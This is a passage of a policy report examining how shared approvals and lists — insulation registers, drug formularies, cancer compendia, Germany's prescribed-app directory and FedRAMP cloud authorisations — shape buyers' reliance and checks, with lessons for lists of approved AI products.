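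The most relevant result for AI lists is that the choice of product mattered little. Average scores ranged from 53% to 67% across vendors, but the vendor explained only 9.9% of the variation between results. Each of the nine leading systems had at least one hospital with a perfect score. Hospitals customise these systems heavily and decide which warnings to use, so two hospitals with the same certified product can have very different protection. Similarly, when a council sets up an AI scribe with its own note templates and microphones, a central test could show that the scribe can write a good note, but not that the council's version does.

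There is little sign here that certification made hospitals careless. The number taking the voluntary test rose from 157 in 2009 to 1,812 in 2018, which suggests that many didn't think a certificate settled whether a system was safe. Classen and colleagues reported that hospitals often rely on market share instead, assuming that a vendor with a large share is less likely to have safety problems. The most popular system did have the highest average score, but the second most popular had one of the lowest. Relying on market share is the kind of mistake Banerjee's diners make when they judge a restaurant by how many people are inside.

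### Home insulation in Australia

The Australian government launched its Home Insulation Program in February 2009 to insulate 2.2 million homes and create jobs during the financial crisis. Installers joined a register, dealt directly with householders and claimed payment from the government. According to the Australian National Audit Office, to register they had to agree to follow the programme's guidelines and the law, meet minimum competency requirements and install insulation to Australian standards.

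The insulation trade had almost no existing checks to build on. An inquiry by the Parliament of Australia heard that the installation of insulation in existing homes had been largely unregulated, and that only South Australia had registration or training standards for installers. Installers had been insulating 65,000 to 70,000 existing homes a year. By the end of March 2010 the government had made 1.16 million payments, equivalent to more than sixteen years' work at the old rate, and audits of installers fell behind.

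Four young installers died, three by electrocution and one from heat exhaustion, and the government ended the programme on 19 February 2010. Climate Control News' *Insulation program represents a litany of failures* also reported 224 house fires. In 2014 a Royal Commission under Ian Hanger found that "each death would, and should, not have occurred" if the government had designed and run the programme properly, as SBS's *Insulation report shows 'dysfunction'* reported. Hanger said no single error explained what had happened and identified seven significant failings, including a department ill-equipped for a programme of this size and a conflict between insulating homes well and stimulating the economy quickly.

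The programme's 20-page central risk register did not mention the dangers to installers until after the first installer death, that of Matthew Fuller in October 2009, according to The Conversation's *Insulation royal commission exposes fatal market flaws*. A private consultant hired to work on the programme's risks told the inquiry that the government "cannot manage a risk for someone else". Hanger called that view flawed, because a risk to the programme included a risk to the people working on it. Officials who run an AI approval list could make the same mistake if they managed the risk of a failed purchase but left the risk of injury to patients for others to manage.

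The 224 fires among 1.16 million paid installations come to about 19 per 100,000, but without the rate from earlier years, we can't tell whether registered installers were unusually dangerous. In *HIP Royal Commission submission (Part 5)*, a defence of the programme, Austin cited research by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, as showing that fires per installation fell substantially while the programme ran. A scheme can cause more fires in total while making each job safer if it pays for many more jobs. A lower fire rate would not contradict Hanger's finding that the deaths were avoidable.

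The Australian case is strong evidence that a government can tie funding to a register before it has adequate checks in place, but it is poor evidence that people misread the register. The four who died were workers, not customers who had trusted a listing, and the findings concern how the government ran the programme, not what householders thought registration meant. The closest parallels among AI lists are probably subsidy schemes like Singapore's and Japan's, where the state pays much of the bill and a small firm with little expertise chooses the supplier.

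### Home insulation in Britain

Britain's recent insulation schemes had far more formal checks than Australia's. Larger energy suppliers must pay for home improvements, mainly for people on low incomes, and only companies registered with TrustMark can do the work. TrustMark is a non-profit that runs a government-endorsed quality scheme. To register, an installer needs a certificate of competence from a certification body, which inspects a sample of the installer's jobs. The national accreditation service checks the certification bodies, and TrustMark also carries out inspections.

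The National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025) reports on inspections that the government commissioned from outside auditors. In the summer of 2025, the auditors visited a random sample of 758 homes with wall insulation fitted under the two current schemes. They found major faults in 98% of homes with external wall insulation and 29% of homes with internal wall insulation, which implies more than 30,000 faulty homes in total. Most of the faults let in water or trapped moisture, which can cause damp and mould. 6% of the external jobs and 2% of the internal ones posed an immediate danger, such as exposed live wiring or too little ventilation for a gas boiler.

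Of the 1,186 households that auditors reached, 428 refused a visit, and people with damp walls may have been keener to accept. But this can't explain the result for external walls. If refusals were equally common for both kinds of insulation, the rate would still be above 60% even if every refusing household had a perfect job. The certification bodies' own audits found major faults in only about half of the external jobs they inspected. They may have found fewer because they looked only at the insulation, while the other auditors also considered its effect on the whole house.

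Inspections missed the problem for years, partly because installers could avoid them. A certification body had to inspect between 3% and 7% of an installer's external wall jobs, depending on the installer's record. An installer could keep its rate low by moving to a new certifier, or by using several at once so that no certifier knew its history. Some installers may also have underreported how many jobs they had done. With so few inspections, it could be cheaper to repair the jobs that failed than to do every job properly. The specialists who were supposed to oversee each project often worked for the installer or depended on it for business.

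Two other government schemes used the same TrustMark system with much better results, so TrustMark's registration can't be the whole explanation. These schemes paid for improvements through councils and housing associations, and a similar random audit found major faults in 12% of external and 10% of internal wall insulation. The National Audit Office notes that the energy department had an agent overseeing its government-funded schemes but not the ones that energy suppliers paid for. Officials also suggested that the workforce on the supplier-funded schemes may have been less skilled. Work under the same registration system had a failure rate of 12% in one place and 98% in another, so a householder could have learned very little from registration without knowing who else was checking the work.

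An energy department spokesperson told Inside Housing that it was "categorically untrue" that there were widespread health and safety risks, and that most affected homes might simply be less energy-efficient than they should be (*Victims of faulty insulation installed through government schemes*). The audit supports this for immediate dangers, but not the idea that the other faults affect only heating bills, since mould can seriously harm people's health. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called the programme an "abject failure" (Eichler, 2026, *Insulation scheme ‘catastrophic fiasco’, MPs say*).

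In its defence, TrustMark says it remains committed to protecting consumers and is helping to find and repair the faulty homes. TrustMark itself warned the department in October 2024, once it had the systems to analyse its own data. It had grown from four employees in 2018 to 74 in 2025, but it depended on a fee of £45 per installation and told auditors that it couldn't afford enough trained inspectors. Installations on the larger scheme had more than tripled in two years. The organisations that run AI lists could have the same problem if applications grow faster than their budgets, as they might on NHS England's fast-growing registry.

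This case has the best evidence of any here that a listing replaced other checks. The government asked energy suppliers to rely on TrustMark for quality. Suppliers had to confirm that an installer was registered, but the schemes gave them no other specific duty to check the work they were paying for. Ofgem, the energy regulator, had overseen quality under earlier versions of the programme, but from 2021 it had to rely on TrustMark too. Senior officials in the department assumed that the system was working. After the faults came to light, some energy suppliers added their own quality checks, which suggests that they could have done more earlier.

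However, Britain's energy suppliers were mostly following instructions, and the National Audit Office did not investigate what they believed about TrustMark's inspections. They also had little to lose from bad work, since other people lived in the houses. NHS England and FedRAMP, by contrast, leave buyers to judge whether an AI product works, so a hospital that skipped its own trial would be ignoring the official guidance.

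## Medicines: formularies and other payment lists

By the time a committee considers adding a drug to a medicine formulary, a regulator has usually examined the evidence that the drug works and is safe. The committee can therefore concentrate on whether the drug is worth its price, an advantage that the officials who ran the insulation registers did not have.

### Licensing a drug and paying for it

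A regulator such as the FDA approves a drug for a specific use, called an indication. According to *Pathways for non-manufacturers to drive generic drug repurposing for cancer*, approval is a formal determination that the drug is safe and effective for that use. American doctors may also legally prescribe the drug for other uses, which is called off-label prescribing.

A licence doesn't mean that a drug is better than other treatments. *Cancer Therapeutic Clinical Trials Supporting FDA Approval and Compendia Inclusion* (2017) found that only 26% of the 76 uses of new cancer drugs it examined had a trial comparing the drug with another available treatment. Formulary committees exist largely to make the choice between similar drugs that licensing leaves open.

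Vázquez-Mourelle, Carracedo-Martínez and Figueiras (2019), in *Impact of removal and restriction of me-too medicines*, describe how hospitals in Galicia, in north-west Spain, choose the medicines on their formularies. Pharmacies outside hospitals can dispense about 11,800 state-funded medicines, at prices that the central government sets. A hospital's formulary usually has no more than 1,000. The hospital's pharmacy and therapeutics committee selects them, and its pharmacists then negotiate prices with the manufacturers.

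Formulary committees look at clinical evidence as well as cost. Suggs, Raina and colleagues (2009), in *Family Physician attitudes about prescribing using a drug formulary*, explain that Ontario's public drug plan has an expert committee review each manufacturer's submission. The plan can leave a drug off if the evidence hasn't shown that it is safe or effective for the people the plan covers, who are mostly over 65.

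In the United States, companies called pharmacy benefit managers do much of the bargaining for employers and insurers. When several similar drugs are on sale, they can make the manufacturers compete by offering a place on the formulary in return for a lower price, as Pharmacy Times' *CVS Health Announces It Will Drop Zepbound, Instead Prioritizing Coverage of Wegovy* explains.

Zepbound, Eli Lilly's brand of tirzepatide, went through both steps and then lost its place over price. The FDA approved it for weight loss in 2023. On 1 July 2025 CVS Caremark, a large benefit manager, removed it from its standard commercial formularies and made Novo Nordisk's rival drug, Wegovy, its preferred choice. CVS Health's *Improving access and affordability to high-cost weight management drugs* (2025) gave cost as the reason and described both drugs as effective. In the study it cited, patients lost 15.4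 to 28.6 pounds on tirzepatide and 13.2 to 22 pounds on semaglutide, the drug in Wegovy. A patient who took the removal to mean that Zepbound was the worse drug would have been mistaken.

Some patients said Wegovy and Zepbound were not interchangeable. Bloomberg Government's *CVS Caremark’s Boosting of Wegovy Over Zepbound Fuels Lawsuits* (2025) reported that they sued, arguing in part that Zepbound was the only drug the FDA had approved for obstructive sleep apnoea. CVS offered a case-by-case review to people who had already tried Wegovy and had lost too little weight or had intolerable side effects.

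In May 2026, after Lilly agreed to a lower price, CVS announced that Zepbound would return to its formularies on 1 October (Myshko 2026, *CVS Caremark to put Zepbound back on formulary and add Foundayo*). Like Anthropic's removal from the Schedule and its return, these changes in status were not evidence about the product's safety.

### What a listing does to prescribing

More patients switched from tirzepatide to another drug of the same type when it lost its place on the formulary. Myshko reports an analysis of medical records in which about 0.6% of tirzepatide patients had been switching each month, compared with 10.2% between June and July 2025. The increase was brief, and its timing makes the formulary change the obvious cause.

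Vázquez-Mourelle and colleagues had a better design for measuring cause and effect because they compared two neighbouring health areas. In February 2015 the main hospital in Santiago de Compostela removed two low molecular weight heparins (drugs that prevent blood clots) from its formulary, restricted a third to patients with severe kidney problems, and left only enoxaparin unrestricted. The researchers regarded the drugs as equally effective. The comparison hospital, in nearby Lugo, made no such change.

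The formulary applied only inside the hospital. Family doctors had no formulary and could still prescribe all the heparins at unchanged prices, but their patients' use of the drugs changed too.

| Drug | Change to the hospital formulary | Immediate change in hospital use | Immediate change in use outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemiparin | Removed | −66.6% | −55.6% |
| Dalteparin | Removed | −73.0% | −92.2% |
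| Tinzaparin | Restricted | −36.1% | −9.0% |
| Enoxaparin | Left unrestricted | +44.9% | +32.6% |

Hardly anyone outside the hospital was taking dalteparin, so the fall in its use is less dramatic than it looks. The fall in bemiparin use involved many more patients. Bemiparin was also the most expensive heparin outside hospital, and the health service saved about €477,000 over the next 21 months.

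Family doctors may have noticed the hospital's decision and taken it as advice about quality. A simpler explanation is that hospital doctors started patients on enoxaparin and family doctors renewed the prescription. The study used monthly totals, which can't distinguish between these explanations. But cost-cutting by family doctors can't explain the whole pattern, because use of dalteparin, the cheapest heparin outside hospital, also fell.

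This spillover doesn't always happen. *Impact of a change of bronchodilator medications in a hospital drug formulary* reports a similar study of inhalers for lung disease, in which the new formulary changed prescribing in the hospital but not outside it. Perhaps family doctors choose inhalers themselves more often than they choose heparins.

Suggs and colleagues point out that most research on formularies uses insurance claims, which record what doctors prescribed but not what they thought of the list. In 2002, they held focus groups with 48 family doctors in four Ontario cities. The doctors saw the formulary mainly as a way to control costs, not as a guide to quality. They called it "red tape" and commonly said they weren't confident it reflected current evidence.

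Many of the doctors followed the formulary anyway. Some said they might prescribe a fully covered drug that wasn't their first choice because the patient could have it at once, or because the plan would pay for a restricted drug only after a covered one failed. Others were worn down by the paperwork. These doctors were responding to a permission, much as Partnoy described with credit ratings, and would have learned nothing new from a clearer disclaimer. The sample was small, and the research team included someone from Merck Frosst Canada, a drug company with an interest in looser restrictions.

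Surveys of American cancer doctors also suggest that payment affects treatment choices separately from evidence. *Compendia for coverage of off-label uses of drugs and biologics* (Abernethy, Hammond and colleagues, 2007) cites one in which up to 40% had changed their preferred treatment because of cost or other problems with reimbursement. In another, researchers asked 310 cancer doctors about bevacizumab for lung cancer after a large trial's results had come out. More than half planned to use it off-label as soon as they could be sure of payment.

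How patients interpret formulary status is much less clear. The experiments on "approved" and "breakthrough" drugs tested a regulator's labels, and patients might think differently about an insurer's list. The names of some lists could mislead them. Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people on low incomes, has "preferred drug lists" in each state. Volerman, Pelczar and colleagues (2022), in *Association between dispensing of low-value oral albuterol*, studied what happened when states removed the oral form of an asthma drug from theirs. Until then, those states had listed it as "preferred", even though it works less well than the inhaled form and has worse side effects, and experts had discouraged its use for decades.

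### Cancer drugs that Medicare must pay for

American cancer care depends heavily on off-label prescribing. Doctors may find that a drug tested and licensed for one cancer also shrinks another, and nobody can realistically apply to the FDA for approval of every combination of drug and tumour. In 2005 the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of cancer centres, estimated that 50% to 75% of uses of cancer drugs were off-label.

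Since 1993 the law has required Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, to pay for off-label cancer treatments that appear in certain drug reference works called compendia. There are now five, and ESMO's *Off Label Drug Coverage in Oncology* says that support from one is enough. A compendium's editors can therefore make Medicare pay for a use that no regulator has approved.

*Reliability of Compendia Methods for Off-Label Oncology Indications* (2009), by Abernethy and colleagues, is the main study of how well these editors did their job. The team chose 14 off-label combinations of drug and cancer, searched for all the published evidence on them, and compared it with the 2006 contents of six compendia. The results cover only five, because one had closed by the time the study came out. Only DRUGDEX, which Medicare began to recognise in 2008, included all 14 combinations.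 The other four included between 2 and 9, and just two combinations appeared in all five. Because a single listing can secure payment, disagreement between compendia tends to favour paying, and the most generous editors can decide the outcome for everyone.

The compendia also cited little of the evidence. For gemcitabine in bladder cancer, the researchers found 43 published trials, but no compendium cited more than seven publications, and one cited none. By 2008 another 25 trial reports had appeared. DRUGDEX increased its citations from 3 to 11, while the others barely changed. The compendia's documentation showed updates in 2008, but only DRUGDEX cited anything published after 2001. Harold Sox, who edited the journal that published the study, called the compendia "inconsistent, incomplete and out-of-date", according to Healio (2010).

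These are strong findings about the editors' methods, but Abernethy and colleagues did not assess whether the compendia's conclusions were right. An editor who cites three good trials may give the same advice as one who cites forty. The sample was also small, and the researchers rechecked only the gemcitabine listing.

Later research is divided. *Cancer Therapeutic Clinical Trials* compared 16 off-label uses in DRUGDEX with 60 FDA-approved uses and found few substantive differences in the overall evidence. The off-label trials were smaller, with a median of 86 patients compared with 264 for a drug's first approval, but each off-label use typically had two trials instead of one. The comparison is reassuring about DRUGDEX but less so about the FDA, because only 18% of all the uses had a trial designed mainly to measure how long patients lived.

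A study by Prasad and colleagues in The BMJ was more critical of the NCCN, whose recommendations form another of the five compendia. The NCCN had made 44 recommendations that went beyond the FDA's approvals, and it cited no evidence for 36% of them, Medicine Matters reported. The FDA approved six of the 44 over roughly the next 21 months.

*Level of evidence used in recommendations by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network* re-examined the same 44 uses and called the evidence "robust". In this analysis, 14 had since gained FDA approval or support from randomised trials, and 13 were already within the FDA's approval or very close to it. Of the remaining 17, eight were for rare cancers or groups of patients with few other options, seven had high response rates in non-randomised studies, and the NCCN later dropped two because better treatments had become available.

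This rebuttal shows that the BMJ study overstated how far the NCCN had departed from the FDA. However, it includes evidence that appeared later, and an insurer paying for a drug had only the evidence available at the time. Response rates also usually measure the share of patients whose tumours shrank, which doesn't always lead to a longer life.

The clearest failure is that a drug can stay on a payment list for a use that has lost its licence. Under its accelerated approval scheme, the FDA can license a drug on early signs of benefit, and the manufacturer must then run further trials to confirm it. Cliff, Rome and colleagues (2023), in *National Comprehensive Cancer Network Guideline Recommendations of Cancer Drugs With Accelerated Approval*, found 21 cancer uses that manufacturers had withdrawn, typically because those trials had failed. Eight were still in the NCCN's guidelines, although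 its panels had updated all the relevant guidelines since the withdrawals. The NCCN's experts may have had good clinical reasons for keeping some of the eight, but their listing meant that Medicare had to keep paying for them.

The NCCN grades its evidence, which could help a careful reader. Cliff and colleagues found that the NCCN gave its top grade to 47% of uses with regular approval and only 3% of those still awaiting confirmation. But its next grade, 2A, covers drugs with very different amounts of evidence. In one type of lymphoma, that grade included both ibrutinib, which researchers had tested on thousands of patients in randomised trials, and selinexor, which had one trial of 134 patients with no comparison group.

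Drugs can get the NCCN's top grade whether or not their trials compared them with the standard treatment. Glaus, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Comparator choice in clinical trials of cancer drugs and recommendation categories*, checked whether trials of FDA-approved cancer drugs had made that comparison, using a German public body's judgement of what the standard treatment was. On average, the NCCN gave its top grade to 46% of patient groups where the trial had used the right comparison and 40% where it had used the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. When there was no comparison at all, the figure was 3%. A doctor could safely infer from a top grade that a trial had compared the drug with something, but not that the drug had beaten the standard treatment.

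### Germany's health apps on prescription

Germany has a payment list for software. Since 2020, doctors have been able to prescribe apps for conditions such as depression, back pain and obesity, and public insurers must pay for any app in an official directory. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices decides within three months whether to list an app. It examines data protection, technical quality, ease of use and evidence that the app helps patients.

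An app in a lower risk class can be listed provisionally before its manufacturer has proved a benefit. The manufacturer then has 12 months to prove one, or 24 at most. For an app in the higher class IIb, the manufacturer has to prove the benefit before the app is listed.

GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the association of the public insurers, counted 74 apps that had entered the directory by the end of 2025. Only 14 had proof of a benefit when they entered. Of the 60 that entered provisionally, 34 had become permanent, 10 were still on trial, and the institute had removed 16 that had not been shown to help. That left 48 permanent apps in the directory. About a third of the provisional apps whose trial was over had failed, and a fifth of the successful ones kept their place only with a narrower scope.

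By then the insurers had spent about €400 million on apps from the directory. Manufacturers set their own prices for the first year. For the 40 apps with a later negotiated price, the average fell from €552 to €227. The insurers paid nearly €8 million for the first year of apps that the institute later removed, and they have no legal right to get that money back. They can reclaim what they paid for those apps after the first year, but more than €25 million of such claims is at risk, partly because nine manufacturers have declared insolvency.

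The migraine-prevention app sinCephalea shows how long a provisional listing can last. It entered the directory in October 2022 at €690. The institute removed it after 24 months because it had seen no proof of a benefit, but a court ordered the institute to reinstate the app while the manufacturer's legal challenge continued. The manufacturer became insolvent in early 2025, yet the app was not permanently removed until January 2026, after another court decision. For this app alone, insurers may have more than €10 million that they cannot recover.

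Some manufacturers have also presented a provisional listing as proof that their app works. GKV-Spitzenverband reports that they advertised "clinically confirmed" effectiveness before the institute had finished its assessment. It also objects to services that send a patient from a short online questionnaire to a video appointment, where a doctor who has never met the patient certifies the need for the app. This removes a check the system relies on, because the patient's own doctor is better placed to judge whether the app is suitable.

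The insurers pay the bills and want to abolish provisional listing, so their report is not neutral. BVMed, which represents medical technology companies, called the report's conclusions one-sided and said it should have discussed whether the requirements for proof are too high or unclear. The entry process is selective. Germany's health ministry says that more than 200 manufacturers had applied by December 2024, when 56 apps were in the directory. Without provisional listing, patients would have waited longer for the 34 apps that did prove a benefit.

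Even a permanent listing may not show how well an app works in ordinary use. Peter Kolominsky-Rabas, who co-wrote a review of the apps' trials, told idw that if the trial results don't generalise, people must seriously question the measured effectiveness. A motivated trial volunteer may use an app every day, while a patient who gets it from a busy doctor may give up after a week.

### Whether AI products have a licence beneath them

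A formulary can reasonably focus on price because a benefit manager who chooses badly between two licensed weight-loss drugs still leaves most patients with a drug that the FDA has found safe and effective. The compendia could rely less on prior review, because the FDA had licensed the drugs but not the uses. Provisionally listed German apps had passed checks on data protection and technical quality, but nobody had yet shown that they helped.

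Some AI products need an equivalent of the drug licence. Software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke is a medical device, and in the United States its maker generally needs the FDA's permission to sell it. This test is often weaker than the one for a new drug, because the maker can usually qualify by showing that the software is about as safe and effective as a device already on the market. Still, a hospital group comparing such products could concentrate on price and local performance, with some confidence that a regulator had looked at each one.

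The lowest-risk devices, including the AI scribes on the NHS registry, get much less scrutiny. Buyers who treated the registration of these devices like a drug licence would be relying largely on the vendor's own claims.

General chatbots go through no such step in the United States or Britain. OpenAI can sell ChatGPT to a government department without first showing a regulator that it is safe and effective for any particular task, and FedRAMP's review covers security. The West Yorkshire council's transcription tool does not need this step either, because it writes up social workers' visits and has no medical purpose. A contracting officer who checks a chatbot's price is doing part of a formulary committee's job, but no regulator has assessed the chatbot first.

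Whether a product is legally a medical device usually depends on the purpose its maker states, which may differ from how people use it. A chatbot sold for drafting letters doesn't become a medical device because a nurse asks it about a dose. This resembles off-label prescribing, except that a regulator has examined at least one use of the drug and may have examined no use of the chatbot.

Governments should not necessarily license chatbots like medicines, because drug licensing is slow and suits products that stay the same. *Cancer Therapeutic Clinical Trials* found a median of 920 days between a cancer drug's first approval and the approval of its next use, including the time needed for new trials. That delay is tolerable for a molecule that will be identical in ten years. Most of the AI models in Facchini's audit were gone or harder to reach within a year, so a chatbot might no longer be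 available by the end of a 920-day review.

Both medicine and the German directory have tried to solve this by allowing products in early and requiring proof later. Cliff and colleagues traced 159 cancer uses through accelerated approval. By October 2022, 78 had gone on to regular approval, manufacturers had withdrawn 21, and 60 were still unconfirmed. Patients got some good drugs sooner, and some that later trials didn't support. This approach is harder for AI because a vendor might replace the model halfway through a 12-month trial, and someone would then have to decide how much of the evidence still applied.

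## FedRAMP: audits and investigations of a shared security approval

For years, auditors have been examining how federal agencies use FedRAMP. FedRAMP approval normally involves independent testing, which most AI listings don't require. Its record can therefore show whether buyers check too little even when an approval is supposed to rest on evidence.

### From the provider's package to an agency's own decision

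The White House's budget office required agencies to use FedRAMP for nearly all their cloud services by June 2014. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how a service gets approved. The process had five main steps:

1. The provider assembles a package of documents. It includes a plan describing the service's security controls (safeguards such as encryption), a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them, and a summary of which controls each customer has to operate for itself.
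2. An accredited outside firm, which the provider hires and pays, tests the controls and adds a report of the results.
3. The government reviews the package. Either a board of chief information officers from three departments gave a provisional approval, or one agency sponsored the service and FedRAMP's office checked the result.
4. FedRAMP lists the service on its public Marketplace, where other agencies can find it.
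5. Each agency that wants the service reads the package and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for its own system. If it is, a senior official signs an "authorization to operate".

Providers then have to send monthly security reports. They must show that they have dealt with high-risk vulnerabilities within 30 days, moderate-risk ones within 90 and low-risk ones within 180, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security over Cloud Computing Technologies at Select Department of Energy Locations* (2023).

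Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022, and the law requires agencies to rely on it to some extent. Under the text in Justia's *2023 U.S. Code* (2023), the security assessment and other materials in a FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate" for an agency's own authorisation. Agencies keep their general duty to protect their information, and FindLaw's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* shows that an agency head can still require more security where there is a "demonstrable need".

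The rules for agencies that FedRAMP (2026) previewed in May are blunter. Without such a finding, agencies must not add their own security requirements. They must tell FedRAMP when they ask a provider for material beyond what FedRAMP requires. Agencies must still issue their own authorisation before using a service, base it on the existing package, and review each later report.

An agency that doesn't repeat the assessor's tests is therefore doing what Congress intended. However, the presumption covers only the quality of the evidence, and each agency still has to decide whether to accept the risks described in the package. An adequate package might describe a risk of leaks that is acceptable to an agency that publishes maps of hiking trails but intolerable to one that stores the names of witnesses. An agency relies too heavily on the shared approval when nobody there reads the package.

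### Five military systems

The clearest evidence of this comes from the Pentagon's internal watchdog. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023) covered a sample of five military systems that ran on three commercial cloud services. All three services had FedRAMP approval at a suitable level and a second approval from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which can require up to 47 additional controls.

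The official responsible for each system still had to read the documents behind those approvals, including the outside assessor's annual reports, the list of unfixed weaknesses and the monthly monitoring reports. None of the five officials could show that they had read everything required. According to the auditors, the officials' explanations varied, but all five believed that the two shared approvals had sufficiently reduced the risks to their systems.

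| System | The official's explanation |
|---|---|
| Army, DoD Explosives Safety Knowledge Enterprise System | Did not know about the requirement, and thought the earlier reviews had already considered the risks |
| Navy, Enterprise Resource Planning | Relied on scans of the Navy's own system and on the shared approvals |
| Air Force, Tailored Multitenancy Integrated Service | Reported reviewing the risks at the start but had no evidence of it, and did not read the later monitoring documents |
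| Air Force, Cloud One | Relied on internal scans after authorising the system |
| Marine Corps, MarineNet | Did not ask for the documents |

The internal scans checked only the military's part of each system, so they couldn't reveal weaknesses in the provider's part, which the unread documents described. The auditors found vulnerabilities there that could let an attacker get around log-in checks, gain extra privileges or change a system's settings. Officials who knew about these could have added their own protections. The auditors warned that the military might be at greater risk of attack, but they didn't trace any attack to the failure to read the documents.

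The auditors did not choose the five systems at random, so the result can't be used to estimate how many military officials skip the documents. Even in a random sample of five, the same result would be compatible with a true rate as low as about half. The auditors said only that the problem could be systemic.

The armed forces responded differently. The Army agreed to review its authorisation by the end of April 2023. The Department of the Navy, which is also responsible for the Marine Corps, accepted that its officials needed better access to the documents and had to review them. But its chief information officer thought some findings might reflect a misunderstanding of the rules or of what officials had told the auditors, and saw no need for a separate re-evaluation of the Navy's system. The Air Force promised to review its guidance but did not say whether it would reconsider its two authorisations.

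DISA objected that the recommendations could be taken to mean reassessing the cloud services, contrary to its practice of "do once – reuse many". The auditors replied that they only wanted officials to read the existing results and consider the risks. DISA was right that repeating the tests would defeat the purpose of a shared approval, but reading a report takes far less work than producing one. DISA also pointed out that a vulnerability can remain open for a long time without increasing the risk, because there are ways to contain it other than patching. The auditors answered that the providers' records didn't show that they had reduced the risk to a low level.

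Unlike the studies of insulation, hospital software and COVID-19 tests, this audit recorded both what buyers believed and a required check that they didn't complete. It is still weaker evidence than an experiment. The officials were explaining themselves to auditors, and saying they thought FedRAMP had covered the check is more comfortable than admitting they hadn't got round to it. There was also no comparison group, so the officials might have left the paperwork unread even for a service with no shared approval.

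Their mistake was also narrower than the one people worry about with AI lists. They relied too heavily on FedRAMP approval as evidence of security, which FedRAMP does examine. Nothing in the audit suggests that they thought FedRAMP had tested whether software gave the right answers.

### Unread reports at other agencies

The DOE Office of Inspector General found a similar problem at the Energy Department. Its auditors reviewed five locations remotely and looked closely at 17 of the 227 cloud systems in use there. Officials at three locations had not done the required monitoring of FedRAMP-approved services. Some assumed another organisation was doing it, and others thought it was too much trouble for contractors to get access to the reports.

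One location had assessed an office software service in 2017 and recorded 112 high-risk weaknesses related to the way the service fixed flaws. The assessment called for a correction plan as soon as possible, but nobody wrote one. Officials relied on the agency that had sponsored the service through FedRAMP to follow up. When the auditors arrived, the officials didn't know whether anyone had fixed the weaknesses. FedRAMP's documentation had warned about this arrangement, because a sponsoring agency might stop using a product and stop monitoring it.

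The auditors wrote that failures to follow the federal rules had led, in at least one case, to "overreliance on FedRAMP". But they also thought that wider use of FedRAMP-approved products could help with several of the problems they found. Staff at headquarters had 627 accounts with a file-sharing service that the department didn't manage, although a more secure, approved version was available. The shared approval didn't make careless use inevitable, since two of the five locations had correctly identified and implemented the controls they were responsible for.

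GAO's 2019 report found gaps in the work agencies did themselves. It examined ten systems at four agencies, and the agencies had fully summarised the results of their own control tests for only three. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, left out the results for 17 controls on one of its systems. The agencies blamed some of the gaps on unclear guidance from FedRAMP.

The same report contains good evidence that sharing reviews is useful. Of the 23 agencies that answered a question about outside assessors, 22 said the assessments were beneficial. Officials said they could authorise services faster because somebody they trusted had already tested them. Eleven agencies thought FedRAMP had made their data more secure, ten saw no change, and one thought its data was less secure because the agency had less control over it. These are opinions rather than measurements of security, but they suggest that agencies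 saved work.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four other agencies. Only three had full continuous monitoring, but the agencies had reviewed the provider's monitoring reports for six. The State Department and the Small Business Administration each had one system for which they couldn't show that they had done so. This is much better than the Pentagon's result, although GAO was checking continuing reports, whereas the Pentagon's auditors also wanted evidence that officials had read the original approval documents. GAO's sample was too small to represent the whole government, but it suggests that unread reports are a recurring problem and that the Pentagon's five out of five is probably not the normal rate.

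### Microsoft's GCC High

An agency that reads the whole package can still be misled if it is incomplete. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2026 that FedRAMP had approved a major Microsoft product without getting the information its reviewers had wanted for years. The reporters used internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of whom they did not name.

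Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a version of Microsoft's office services for highly sensitive government information. In early 2020 the Justice Department authorised it for its own use, after an outside assessment and a review by its own staff. This put GCC High on FedRAMP's Marketplace as "in process", and FedRAMP began its own review that April. Other agencies could adopt the product before that review finished.

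FedRAMP's reviewers asked for data-flow diagrams, which show how data moves between servers and where the service encrypts and decrypts it. Without these, they couldn't tell whether a message was protected along the whole path. Microsoft said it would be too difficult to draw them for every service, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, its email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out the details the reviewers needed. Members of the review team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams.

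By October 2023, FedRAMP's staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 detailed technical sessions. That is about twelve weeks of full-time work for one person, spread over three and a half years. Brian Conrad, then FedRAMP's interim director, told Microsoft that the review was over and the company would have to start again if it still wanted approval.

The Justice Department took Microsoft's side. At a meeting that December, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, criticised FedRAMP's work, according to two people who were there. She had approved GCC High in 2020 and could have taken the blame for a serious hack if FedRAMP had refused it. Replacing it would also have been expensive, and the department considered it an improvement on its old data centres.

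FedRAMP's next director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team, which got through only two of the product's many services, Exchange Online and Teams. The reviewers found fundamental problems with how Microsoft looked for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

FedRAMP nevertheless authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, more than four and a half years after the review began. The team wrote in its summary that refusing would affect the agencies already using it. By then the product had also spread to defence contractors such as Boeing, and the Justice Department's authorisation had signalled to other agencies that it met federal standards. In the models of herding, early choices mislead later buyers, and here they also made it harder for the official reviewers to refuse.

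The authorisation came with conditions for continued oversight and a cover report warning of deficiencies and unknown risks. FedRAMP told agencies to read the package carefully and take any questions to Microsoft. This disclosure was honest, but only officials who opened the package would see the warning, and the Pentagon's auditors had found five officials who couldn't show that they had done all the required reading.

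Microsoft disputes much of this account. It says it provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout, and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so each provider had to guess how much detail to include. John Bergin, who represented the company in the talks, conceded that something was always missing from its diagrams but blamed the lack of a standard. The reviewers say they gave Microsoft a template. Microsoft also says it never received the final team's criticisms and has since met the conditions of the authorisation.

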